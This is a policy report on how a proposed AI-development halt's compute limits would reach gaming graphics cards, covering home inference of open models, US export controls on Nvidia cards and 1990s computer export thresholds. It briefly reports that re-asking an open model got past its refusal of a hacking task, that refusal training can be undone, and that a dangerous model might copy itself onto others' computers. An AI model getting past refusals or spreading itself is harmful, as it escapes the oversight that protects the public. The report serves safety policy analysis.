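MIRI's draft sets the cluster limit at 16 H100-equivalents and rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit equals about 76 RTX 5090s. Two other measures in the draft are stricter for gaming cards. The first is total processing performance (TPP), a score from US export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 in its fastest 16-bit mode, which is less precise than the one most training uses, and 38 cards exceed the limit. The second is total memory, which the draft caps at 1,280 GB, the amount in 40 cards. Because the draft counts chips in the same place together, a large gaming café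 with an RTX 5090 at every seat could be over the limit from the first day.

A rack of gaming cards is still unusual in a home. The 24 cards that Luo's team began with filled three servers, and at full power the cards alone would draw almost 14 kilowatts, as much as several electric ovens. Nvidia also blocks gaming cards from sending data directly to one another. The team modified Nvidia's driver software to allow this, which cut the delay in each transfer from 14.3 microseconds to 0.4, and linked the servers with data-center networking equipment. Rules at this level would mostly affect small companies, university laboratories and a few serious hobbyists. These groups would have a reason to use gaming cards, because the team estimates that an RTX 5090 does about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200, a newer version of the H100.

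Ordinary people do own single cards, which they use to play games. If officials cut the cluster limit as fast as methods improve, it would fall from 76 cards to one in 3.9 years with 3× improvement a year, 1.9 years with 10× and just over a year with 60×. After that, owning an RTX 5090 outside a monitored facility would break the rule even if its owner never trained a model. The cluster limit would reach one card before the training limit reaches one card-year, because the draft is designed to make an illegal run take two years and assumes that the chips run faster.

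The limit reaches slower machines later. The table below uses the training limit again and gives the number of years until it falls to what each kind of hardware can do in one year, assuming the hardware does not improve. The laptop figure assumes a machine without a separate graphics card, running at a hundredth of the RTX 5090's speed.

| Hardware | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 RTX 5090s | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
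| One RTX 5090 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| One RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary laptop (assumed speed) | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The limit reaches the mid-range card about a year after the top one at 3× a year, and four months after it at 60×. Exempting all but the most expensive cards would therefore not keep most gamers out of the rules for long. The limit reaches the laptop 4.2 years after the top card at 3×, and about 13 months after it at 60×. At the fastest rate, a government would go from first having to control gaming computers to having to control almost every computer in use in little more than a year.

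## Running dangerous models at home

A gaming computer can run models that it would need centuries to train. If someone trained a dangerous model and published it, people might be able to run it at home years before a falling training limit reached their computers. MIRI's plan is meant to stop development before such a model exists, and it leaves people free to run the models they already have.

### Why a card can run what it cannot train

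Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its roughly 14 billion parameters and run it. Training it took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At the speed assumed in the worked calculation, an RTX 5090 would need about 600 years to do that many operations, but it can run the finished model with memory to spare.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it, mostly because training involves far more text. A model processes trillions of tokens during training and perhaps a few thousand to answer a question. Developers have also been training small models for longer, which improves them without increasing the compute needed to run them. By August 2025 they were using about 20 times as much data per parameter as the usual rule of thumb, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

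Running a model also takes less memory than training it. A finished model compressed to four bits per parameter needs about half a byte for each one, so an RTX 5090 can run a model with about 40 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as it can hold during training.

### What fits on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long the abilities of the best models take to reach a computer with one top gaming card. It fitted a trend line to the scores of the best open models small enough for such a card and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average distance between them. The small models were 6 to 12 months behind, depending on the test:

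| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

On GPQA-Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, had scored 75%. The four results are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

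Epoch counted a model as small enough to run on an RTX 4090 if it had at most 28 billion parameters, or 40 billion for an RTX 5090, with each parameter stored in four bits. A 40-billion-parameter model takes up about 22 GB of the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory, and most of the rest holds the model's record of the text it is working on. Epoch allowed for about 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models can average 20,000, which on the same assumptions would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on that card.

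Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. Epoch relied on published scores rather than testing the compressed models on a gaming card, so its figures probably leave out any ability lost in compression.

A rough check using Epoch AI's later data gives a lag of about eleven months for 2026. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090 after compression. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index in March 2025 with 144.6. Because the newer model's score is uncertain, the true lag could be anywhere from about six to fourteen months.

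People with cheaper cards can run such models too, by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* (2026) describes a home computer running a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model from April 2026 with less than half of it on the graphics card. It wrote 35 to 40 tokens a second, much faster than people read. The model is fast because it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token wrote about 4.5 tokens a second, which the writer found close to unusable.

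Better models also make old computers more capable. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the score of the best open model a laptop could run doubled every 10.7 months, though the hardware barely changed. A government that tracked only sales of new hardware would miss this.

### What needs a small cluster

The best open models are far too large for one card. Barnett estimates that the weights (parameters) of the top ones take up around 1 TB, which would fill the memory of 32 RTX 5090s or 13 H100s, with no room left for the text being processed. But MIRI's draft allows clusters slightly larger than that outside monitored data centers, so a company or well-funded group could still run the best open models of 2026 on one.

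These larger models are also closer to the frontier. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models (those with private weights) by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the closed one, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

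Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The essay *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the private results could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose software can have faults that lower the scores.

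A general score is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability more directly. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers that result weaker because it used fewer networks than short tasks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

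AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

More recent figures are similar. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. It also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In September, open models trailed by about seven months on a very different test, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

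Models with this level of ability may take much longer to fit on a gaming card. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, one card would be about two years behind, at least twice the lag Epoch found on general tests. The forecast is weak evidence because it comes from a conference talk by someone in the industry. But a longer lag on difficult, extended work is plausible, because small models can store less knowledge and may owe more of their scores to tuning.

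### Once a dangerous model exists

Barnett argues that training a catastrophically dangerous model would change what governments have to control, even if nobody released it. They would need to monitor inference at the developer and watch for anyone copying the weights out. Inspectors would also have to monitor every other cluster that could run the model, however small, either to detect forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or to check that the chips ran only approved models.

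Destroying the model is complicated because no one can prove that no copies remain. A large training run puts copies on many chips at once and saves more along the way. Even with a tamper-proof log of the run, someone might recover the weights from physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer would be in the best position to do this and might have a strong motive, since the model would be extremely valuable. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

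If the developer shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had succeeded. After public release, there would be no realistic way to recall the weights. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, in which case preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

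Publishing the weights also removes most safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once others have the weights, and that users can often undo training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times got around the refusal. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but so far it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

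If a dangerous model were published and could run on one gaming card, a government determined to stop people from using it would have to monitor what they ran on their home computers. The training limit would not help, because running a published model involves no training.

How much a home computer would matter depends on the kind of danger. AISI allowed the models it tested up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack a simulated network. A home computer writing 40 tokens a second would take about a month to produce that many, although much of the total is text the model reads, which is faster. One person could plausibly wait that long for a cyberattack, but speeding up AI research would probably take many copies of a model running at once. Barnett similarly argues that if models that become more capable by running for longer need a lot of computing power to become dangerous, only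 large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

Barnett also considers models that could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. A dangerous model with those abilities could spread to computers whose owners never chose to run it. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and warns that even these might fail.

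### Why MIRI would let people run existing models

MIRI's regime permits inference on existing models mainly because MIRI's researchers do not consider those models catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues also say a ban would be unworkable for the many open models already in circulation. They would only try to prevent large modifications, by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. People lose less from a halt if they can keep using AI, and Scher and colleagues count this as a reason for countries to join.

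Verifying that no one is training new models is much easier than checking that existing models are not doing something dangerous. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could slow the connections in a data center and leave it able to run models but not train them. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult it would be to check what existing models are doing, and think it might become impossible if models improved enough before the halt.

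They judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That was more than a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since. Barnett's 2026 paper still treats existing systems as safe enough to run, but warns that AI companies could soon build catastrophically dangerous ones. The case for leaving inference unrestricted would no longer hold if a model could substantially automate AI research, because it could find more efficient training methods without breaking the training limit.

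A model that seemed safe when the halt began could later become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues give the example of a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at some critical task, and they want officials to keep watching for this. Users could also retrain a model on a small scale, since many useful modifications take far less computation than the draft's reporting threshold.

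The lags measured by Epoch and AISI come from a period when open developers could train whatever they liked. A halt would stop most of that training, including much of the work on small models. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, took more training compute than the draft would allow. The lags are therefore most useful for judging how late a halt could begin. If the first dangerous model is closed, governments might have four months to a year before an open developer matches it. A halt that began during that time could concentrate on the developer's data centers and on preventing theft. If the halt began after an open release, the model would already be on private hardware, and governments would have to choose between monitoring that hardware and accepting that people would run the model.

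## Export limits that already cover gaming graphics cards

Since November 2023 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest gaming cards to China and several other countries. Officials wrote the rule mainly for data-center chips, but the top gaming cards had become fast enough to exceed its limit. Nvidia responded with versions that do AI arithmetic more slowly but run games almost as well.

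With these cards, a government limit on computing speed has already reached consumer hardware. They also give a rough estimate of what a similar cap could do under a halt: slowing only the AI functions of gaming cards would delay the date when a falling limit reaches home computers by a few months to a little over a year.

### How the rule came to cover a gaming card

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, to keep the Chinese military from benefiting from AI models trained on them. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then learned that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well. Its wider follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), classifies chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP).

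A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. So does one that scores 1,600 or more if its performance density is high. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by using more small chips.

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if they score below 4,800, whatever their density. The agency added this exemption to keep the rule from covering more consumer chips over time. Many gaming cards depend on it. The RTX 5080, one step below Nvidia's top card, scores about 3,600 on a chip of 378 square millimeters. That gives it a density of 9.5, above the limit of 5.92 for data-center chips. The mid-range RTX 5070 also exceeds that limit, with a score of 1,975 and a density of 7.5. If Nvidia sold either chip for data centers, it would need a license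 to export it to China.

The exemption therefore depends on what a chip is for. It would be hard to base a training limit on the same distinction, because a card bought for games can contribute as much to a training run as one bought for AI.

Gaming chips at 4,800 or above need a license too, but the rule is more lenient for them than for data-center chips. A seller with a written purchase order can notify the agency before the first shipment to China instead of applying for a license. Officials then have 25 days to object. Sellers can't use this route for military buyers.

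On October 17, 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the RTX 4090, then its top gaming card, along with data-center chips such as the A100 and H100. The restricted destinations included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China. A week later, Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the government had brought the start date forward for some of Nvidia's products. The change applied only to data-center chips, so the RTX 4090 kept the original date of November 17.

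Despite the notification route, Nvidia could not sell the full RTX 4090 in China as of April 2024, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024).

### Working out the scores

The formula in the rule is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the first two terms together are usually just the speed on the data sheet. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

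Most chips support several number formats, and the rule counts the highest score among them. It uses dense speeds, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published speeds, except those for the two Chinese versions and the H100.

| Card | Speed (trillions of operations a second) × bits | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 284.7 × 8 | 2,278 | 53% below |
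| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 10% above |
| RTX 4090D (China) | Estimated from its graphics speed | about 4,700 | 2% below |
| RTX 5080 | 450.2 × 8 | 3,602 | 25% below |
| RTX 5090 | 838 × 8 | 6,704 | 40% above |
| RTX 5090D (China) | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 1% below |
| H100 (data center) | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 230% above |

The top gaming card went from less than half of the limit to above it in one generation. The RTX 5080 is still exempt, but a successor a third faster would not be. In the 1990s, ordinary computers also became fast enough to exceed fixed export limits.

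The score can also be a poor guide to how fast a card trains AI models. The RTX 4090 and 5090 reach their highest scores in modes that add up results with less precision. At the BF16 precision common in training, the RTX 4090 scores about 2,640 and the RTX 5090 about 3,350, so neither would exceed 4,800. In principle, Nvidia could bring the RTX 5090 under the limit by slowing only its other modes.

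### Cards designed to fit under the limit

Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 in China with the RTX 4090D, which uses a modified version of the same chip with fewer active cores. Its ordinary graphics speed is 73.5 trillion operations a second, compared with 82.6 trillion for the original. If its AI speed is also 11% lower, it scores about 4,700 under the export rules.

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, had warned chipmakers against this kind of redesign. If they built a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But PC Gamer reported in April 2024 that Nvidia could still sell the RTX 4090D. Some people had thought it couldn't because of a limit of 70 trillion weighted operations a second in a US document, but that limit applied to whole computer systems and used a different measure.

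The RTX 5090 was harder to adapt. Nvidia had to cut its score by more than 28%, from 6,704 to below 4,800, and removing that many cores would have made the card much slower in games. The RTX 5090D, which went on sale in China in January 2025, kept all 21,760 main processing cores, the same clock speeds and the same 32 GB of memory, according to TechNode (2025). Only its AI speed was lower, with an advertised 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352 trillion, for 4-bit numbers with zero-skipping. Halving 2,375 to remove the effect of zero-skipping, then multiplying by four bits, gives a score of 4,750.

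Nvidia had slowed gaming cards for one kind of work before. During the cryptocurrency boom it sold "Lite Hash Rate" cards, whose software detected mining programs and slowed the card while they ran, but let games run at full speed. People got around the limiter fairly quickly, according to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*. A government would find it harder to limit AI training than Nvidia did to limit mining. Mining programs repeat a narrow set of calculations, whereas training uses much the same arithmetic as running a model, and games now run AI models too.

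### From speed to memory

The RTX 5090D lasted only a few months. 3DTested's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China* (June 2025) reported that the US government had extended its new restrictions on the H20, a data-center chip, to the gaming card. Officials were reportedly worried about memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. TPP does not include bandwidth, and the RTX 5090D had the same bandwidth as the full RTX 5090, 1,792 GB a second.

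That account relies on leaks and trade-press reports, but Nvidia's next card is consistent with it. In August 2025 the company replaced the RTX 5090D with the RTX 5090D V2, which has 25% less bandwidth and 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. DLCompare's *Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 launches in China with reduced specs* lists the same number of cores for both cards.

Less memory mainly affects people who run models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cut lowers the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to 28 billion. Bandwidth affects how fast the model writes, because a card normally has to read every parameter it uses for each new token. A 28-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits takes up roughly 15 GB, so the most the full card could write is about 116 tokens a second:

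1,792 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 116

The figure for the V2 is about 87. That is still much faster than anyone reads, so a person using the model at home would hardly notice the difference, but a company serving thousands of users would need more cards.

Gamers lost even less. Pabia (2025) reports in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China* that the hardware site EXPreview found the V2 virtually identical to the RTX 5090D in games. In a Russian review a year later, *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) found that the card was about 5% behind the full RTX 5090 at high resolutions and that its limits mattered mainly for AI.

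### The position in late 2026

US rules still limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and Nvidia still makes cards that comply. But China has added its own restrictions. On May 15, 2026, it stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. China had already told its largest AI companies to stop buying several Nvidia products because it considered Chinese chips good enough.

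It is unclear how completely China has enforced the import ban. *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reported that customs officials had notified shipping companies and card manufacturers. But in June the Chinese manufacturer Colorful denied that there had been any such decision and said it was still making and selling the card, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026).

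By then people were also using the V2 for AI. Asia Times described hobbyists using their cards to run open models at home, and quoted a Chinese columnist who said many AI developers used the V2 for training and inference. The Next Web reported that AI companies without access to better chips could install large numbers of V2s in racks.

Purchases of this kind grew through the year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, citing the Financial Times in October, put the total at more than a million gaming and workstation cards. A million cards scoring just under 4,800 each would have the same combined score as about 300,000 H100s, but they would be less useful because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections to one another.

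News of a much larger order came a week later. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* (2026) reported that the companies wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally obtain.

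Nvidia, which calls the US curbs "outdated," might fill only 5% to 10% of China's $35 billion in orders for the RTX PRO 5500, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. By November the estimate had fallen to 1% of $70 billion in orders, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* attributed to a shortage of supply. So Nvidia's production, more than the US speed limit, determined how many of these cards Chinese companies could get.

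The export rule has this weakness because it scores each chip separately. MIRI's cluster limit adds the chips' scores together, so it would cover a warehouse full of slower cards. A cluster would need 54 RTX 5090Ds to exceed the limit, or 38 full RTX 5090s.

### How much time a cap could gain

A halt could in principle require similar caps on gaming cards everywhere. Suppose the 29% cut in the RTX 5090D applied to every AI format, including BF16, which the export rule did not require Nvidia to slow. The training limit would then reach the slower card about four months later than an uncut one if methods improved 3× a year, and about two months later if they improved 10×, by the formula in the worked calculation.

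A deeper cut would gain more time, but only a limited amount. Nvidia's cards do most of their AI arithmetic in specialized units called Tensor Cores. If Nvidia disabled those completely, the RTX 5090 could still do 104.8 trillion BF16 operations a second on the ordinary cores it needs for graphics. That is half its normal BF16 speed, so the limit would reach the card about seven and a half months later if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or less than four months later if it fell by a factor of 10.

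The loss would be greater for people who train with 8-bit numbers, as Luo's team did. The comparable 8-bit mode on the Tensor Cores peaks at 419 trillion operations a second, four times the speed of the ordinary cores. Losing it would delay the crossing by about 15 months at 3× and seven months at 10×. These estimates assume that training uses the same share of peak speed on both kinds of core.

A cut that deep would hurt games, because they now use AI too. Nvidia's DLSS software renders part of each scene conventionally and has an AI model generate the rest. Nvidia says the model produces the vast majority of pixels with a fraction of the usual computation. The 5090D shows that a card can lose 29% of its AI speed and still run games well, but that doesn't mean gamers would accept losing all of it.

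A cap could avoid the problem of the ordinary cores by detecting training and slowing the whole card, as the mining limiter did. The card's software would then have to recognize what its owner was running, which resembles the on-chip monitoring some researchers have proposed for data centers.

### Rules on sales and rules on ownership

The export rule mostly affects companies that sell or ship chips across borders. A person in the United States can buy an RTX 5090 without a license and train whatever they like on it. The rule does not provide for inspections of how people in China use the gaming cards they already own. It restricts some uses, especially by the military, but officials enforce it mainly through manufacturers and exporters.

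Regulating chip designers is much easier than regulating owners, because a few companies design nearly all gaming chips and can change a product before it leaves the factory. The RTX 5090D needed no cooperation from its buyers, so its success is weak evidence about whether a government could enforce a limit in people's homes.

A limit on sales also does not cover cards already sold, which matters more when the limit keeps falling. The RTX 5090D was 1% under the limit when it went on sale. If the limit had been falling by a factor of three each year, the card would have exceeded it in about four days. Manufacturers could keep designing slower cards for new customers, but the authorities would still have to decide what to do about the faster ones already in people's computers.

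## Computer export thresholds in the 1990s

US officials faced a similar problem with personal computers in the 1990s. They restricted computer exports based on computing speed, and loosened the limits six times between 1993 and January 2001, largely because ordinary machines kept reaching them. Officials enforcing a halt could not raise the limit in the same way, because that would permit the training they wanted to prevent.

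Researchers advising the US government also developed a method for judging when a limit on computing power can no longer be enforced. The method suits a halt too, although some of their reasons for calling a machine uncontrollable would be weaker under a worldwide ban.

### How the limits met the PC

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Supercomputers were fairly easy to control because they were large, manufacturers built only a few, and buyers needed the maker's help long after the sale (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

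Personal computers were small, and companies around the world made millions of them. In January 1985, the Commerce Department gave up controlling exports of the first generation, including the IBM PC-XT, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995).

The government kept its controls on the fastest machines. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated exports of about ten named models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold, which classed any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer.

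MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the score from a computer's hardware, mainly how fast its processors could do different kinds of arithmetic and the length of the numbers they processed. Like the TPP score that now applies to gaming cards, it did not depend on the software or the owner's intended use.

The Clinton administration proposed raising the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, but settled for 1,500 after talks with Japan. In 1996 it divided countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of South America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had fifty countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel, and set a lower limit for military users than for civilians. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could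 buy almost nothing.

| Date | What the threshold covered | Civilian users (MTOPS) | Military users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | License for tier 3 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | License for tier 3 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from February 2000) |
| August 2000 | License for tier 3 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
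| January 2001 | License for tier 3 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | License for tier 3 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because a computer that met the definition of a supercomputer needed special safeguards as well as a license. The table leaves out the February 2000 increase in the civilian limit for tier 3 to 20,000.

By the end of the decade, home computers had passed the earlier limits. According to Wagner, in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, Intel rated its Pentium III, a common PC chip, at about 930 to 2,630 MTOPS depending on the version. The slowest version was almost five times as fast as the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. The fastest exceeded the limit of 2,000 that had applied to military users in Russia and China until February 2000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance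 Computers and Export Control Policy*, most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 by 2004, so some were fast enough that a Chinese company would have needed a license for them in 1998.

### The floor under a workable limit

Goodman's team started from three conditions for useful export controls: some important military tasks require very fast computers, some hostile or unreliable countries are capable of carrying out those tasks, and governments can keep the computers from those countries. If the third condition fails, the controls cannot work, however desirable they are.

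The third condition sets a floor for the limit. Goodman and colleagues defined this floor as the speed of the fastest computer a country of concern could get despite the controls, either by importing a machine that was too hard to track or by building its own. A limit below the floor would burden manufacturers and do little to stop a determined buyer. By 1995 the hard-to-track imports were faster than anything Russia, China or India could build, so they set the floor.

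How hard a computer was to track depended on more than its speed. The most obvious other factor was the number of machines, and companies' estimates of when tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Small machines were also easier to move than large ones, and a manufacturer that sold through dealers might not know who had its products. Old machines changed hands, and one company told the researchers that customers removed half its high-end systems within four years of installation.

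Upgrades were another problem. In 1994, a Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could import a small version legally and add processors later without telling anyone. The company was confident it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how much faster upgrades had made them.

On this basis, Goodman's team judged that a computer of this type became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale. They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The government still set its threshold for a supercomputer at 1,500 MTOPS, far below the floor.

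Military tasks determined how high a limit could usefully go. The researchers asked specialists for the slowest computer that could do each task. One group of tasks began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included military weather forecasting, at around 10,000. A limit between the floor and the first group could keep both groups out of reach. Once the floor rose above the level a task required, the government could no longer use the limit to restrict that task, as had already happened with the design of a basic nuclear weapon.

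The researchers noted that better algorithms tended to reduce the computing power needed for a problem of a given size, and that breakthroughs could reduce it sharply. Algorithmic progress in AI has the same effect. In the 1990s, however, hardware was improving much faster than algorithms, so the study concentrated on the rising floor.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

Another weakness was that MTOPS applied to single computers, with no approved way to score a cluster, in which several computers share the work over a network. Goodman's team found that about sixteen workstations could match more expensive systems on a considerable number of tasks. Governments could do little to control clusters, because people could build them from ordinary machines, standard network equipment and free software.

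The researchers still did not count clusters when working out the floor for the export limit. The links between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters did poorly on problems such as weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange data. A limit based on what clusters could do would have lifted controls on supercomputers that were much more useful for those problems.

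Five years later this omission was harder to defend. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programs for Congress, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit President Clinton had set for Russia and China in August 2000, and equal on paper to 27 of the fastest Pentium IIIs. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

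Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters but that running one was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The extra work would have slowed a weapons program but not necessarily stopped it.

MTOPS had also become a poor measure of single machines. The score depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, government and industry experts found that computers' real performance differed from their scores by up to a factor of two. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, adopted a replacement that measures speed in trillions of operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that this merely substituted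 one measure of speed for another.

MIRI's draft avoids the scoring problem by counting linked chips together. Inspectors would still have to find out that ordinary-looking computers in different places are connected, which export rules never required.

### The argument over raising the limits

Computer companies said the limits cost them sales without keeping technology from anyone. In June 1993 an executive at Sun Microsystems complained that Taiwanese and Korean companies, which were not bound by the same rules, were taking Sun's customers. According to Johnston, the American Electronics Association compared turning a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer to using "a Lego set."

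The Clinton White House said in *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control. National security agencies had also found no speed that clearly separated militarily useful computers from the rest. The administration wanted to stop choosing limits case by case and tie them to what companies were selling in large numbers. But the Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. By January 2001 the administration preferred to drop most controls on computer hardware.

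Critics of the increases could point to American computers that had reached military and nuclear weapons researchers abroad. After the 1996 change, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was military, and the number of licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that seventeen computers then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Another, made by Sun, reached a Chinese military research institute through a distributor in Hong Kong. In November 1997 Congress ordered exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

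GAO also questioned the evidence for the floor. It found that the Stanford study had no empirical support for calling computers uncontrollable and gave only vague cutoffs for the factors involved. Officials also could not explain why the limit for military users was 2,000 MTOPS, well below the study's floor. These objections are fair, since the two-year rule was a judgment about resale and dealers, and the researchers never estimated what it would have cost to track the machines.

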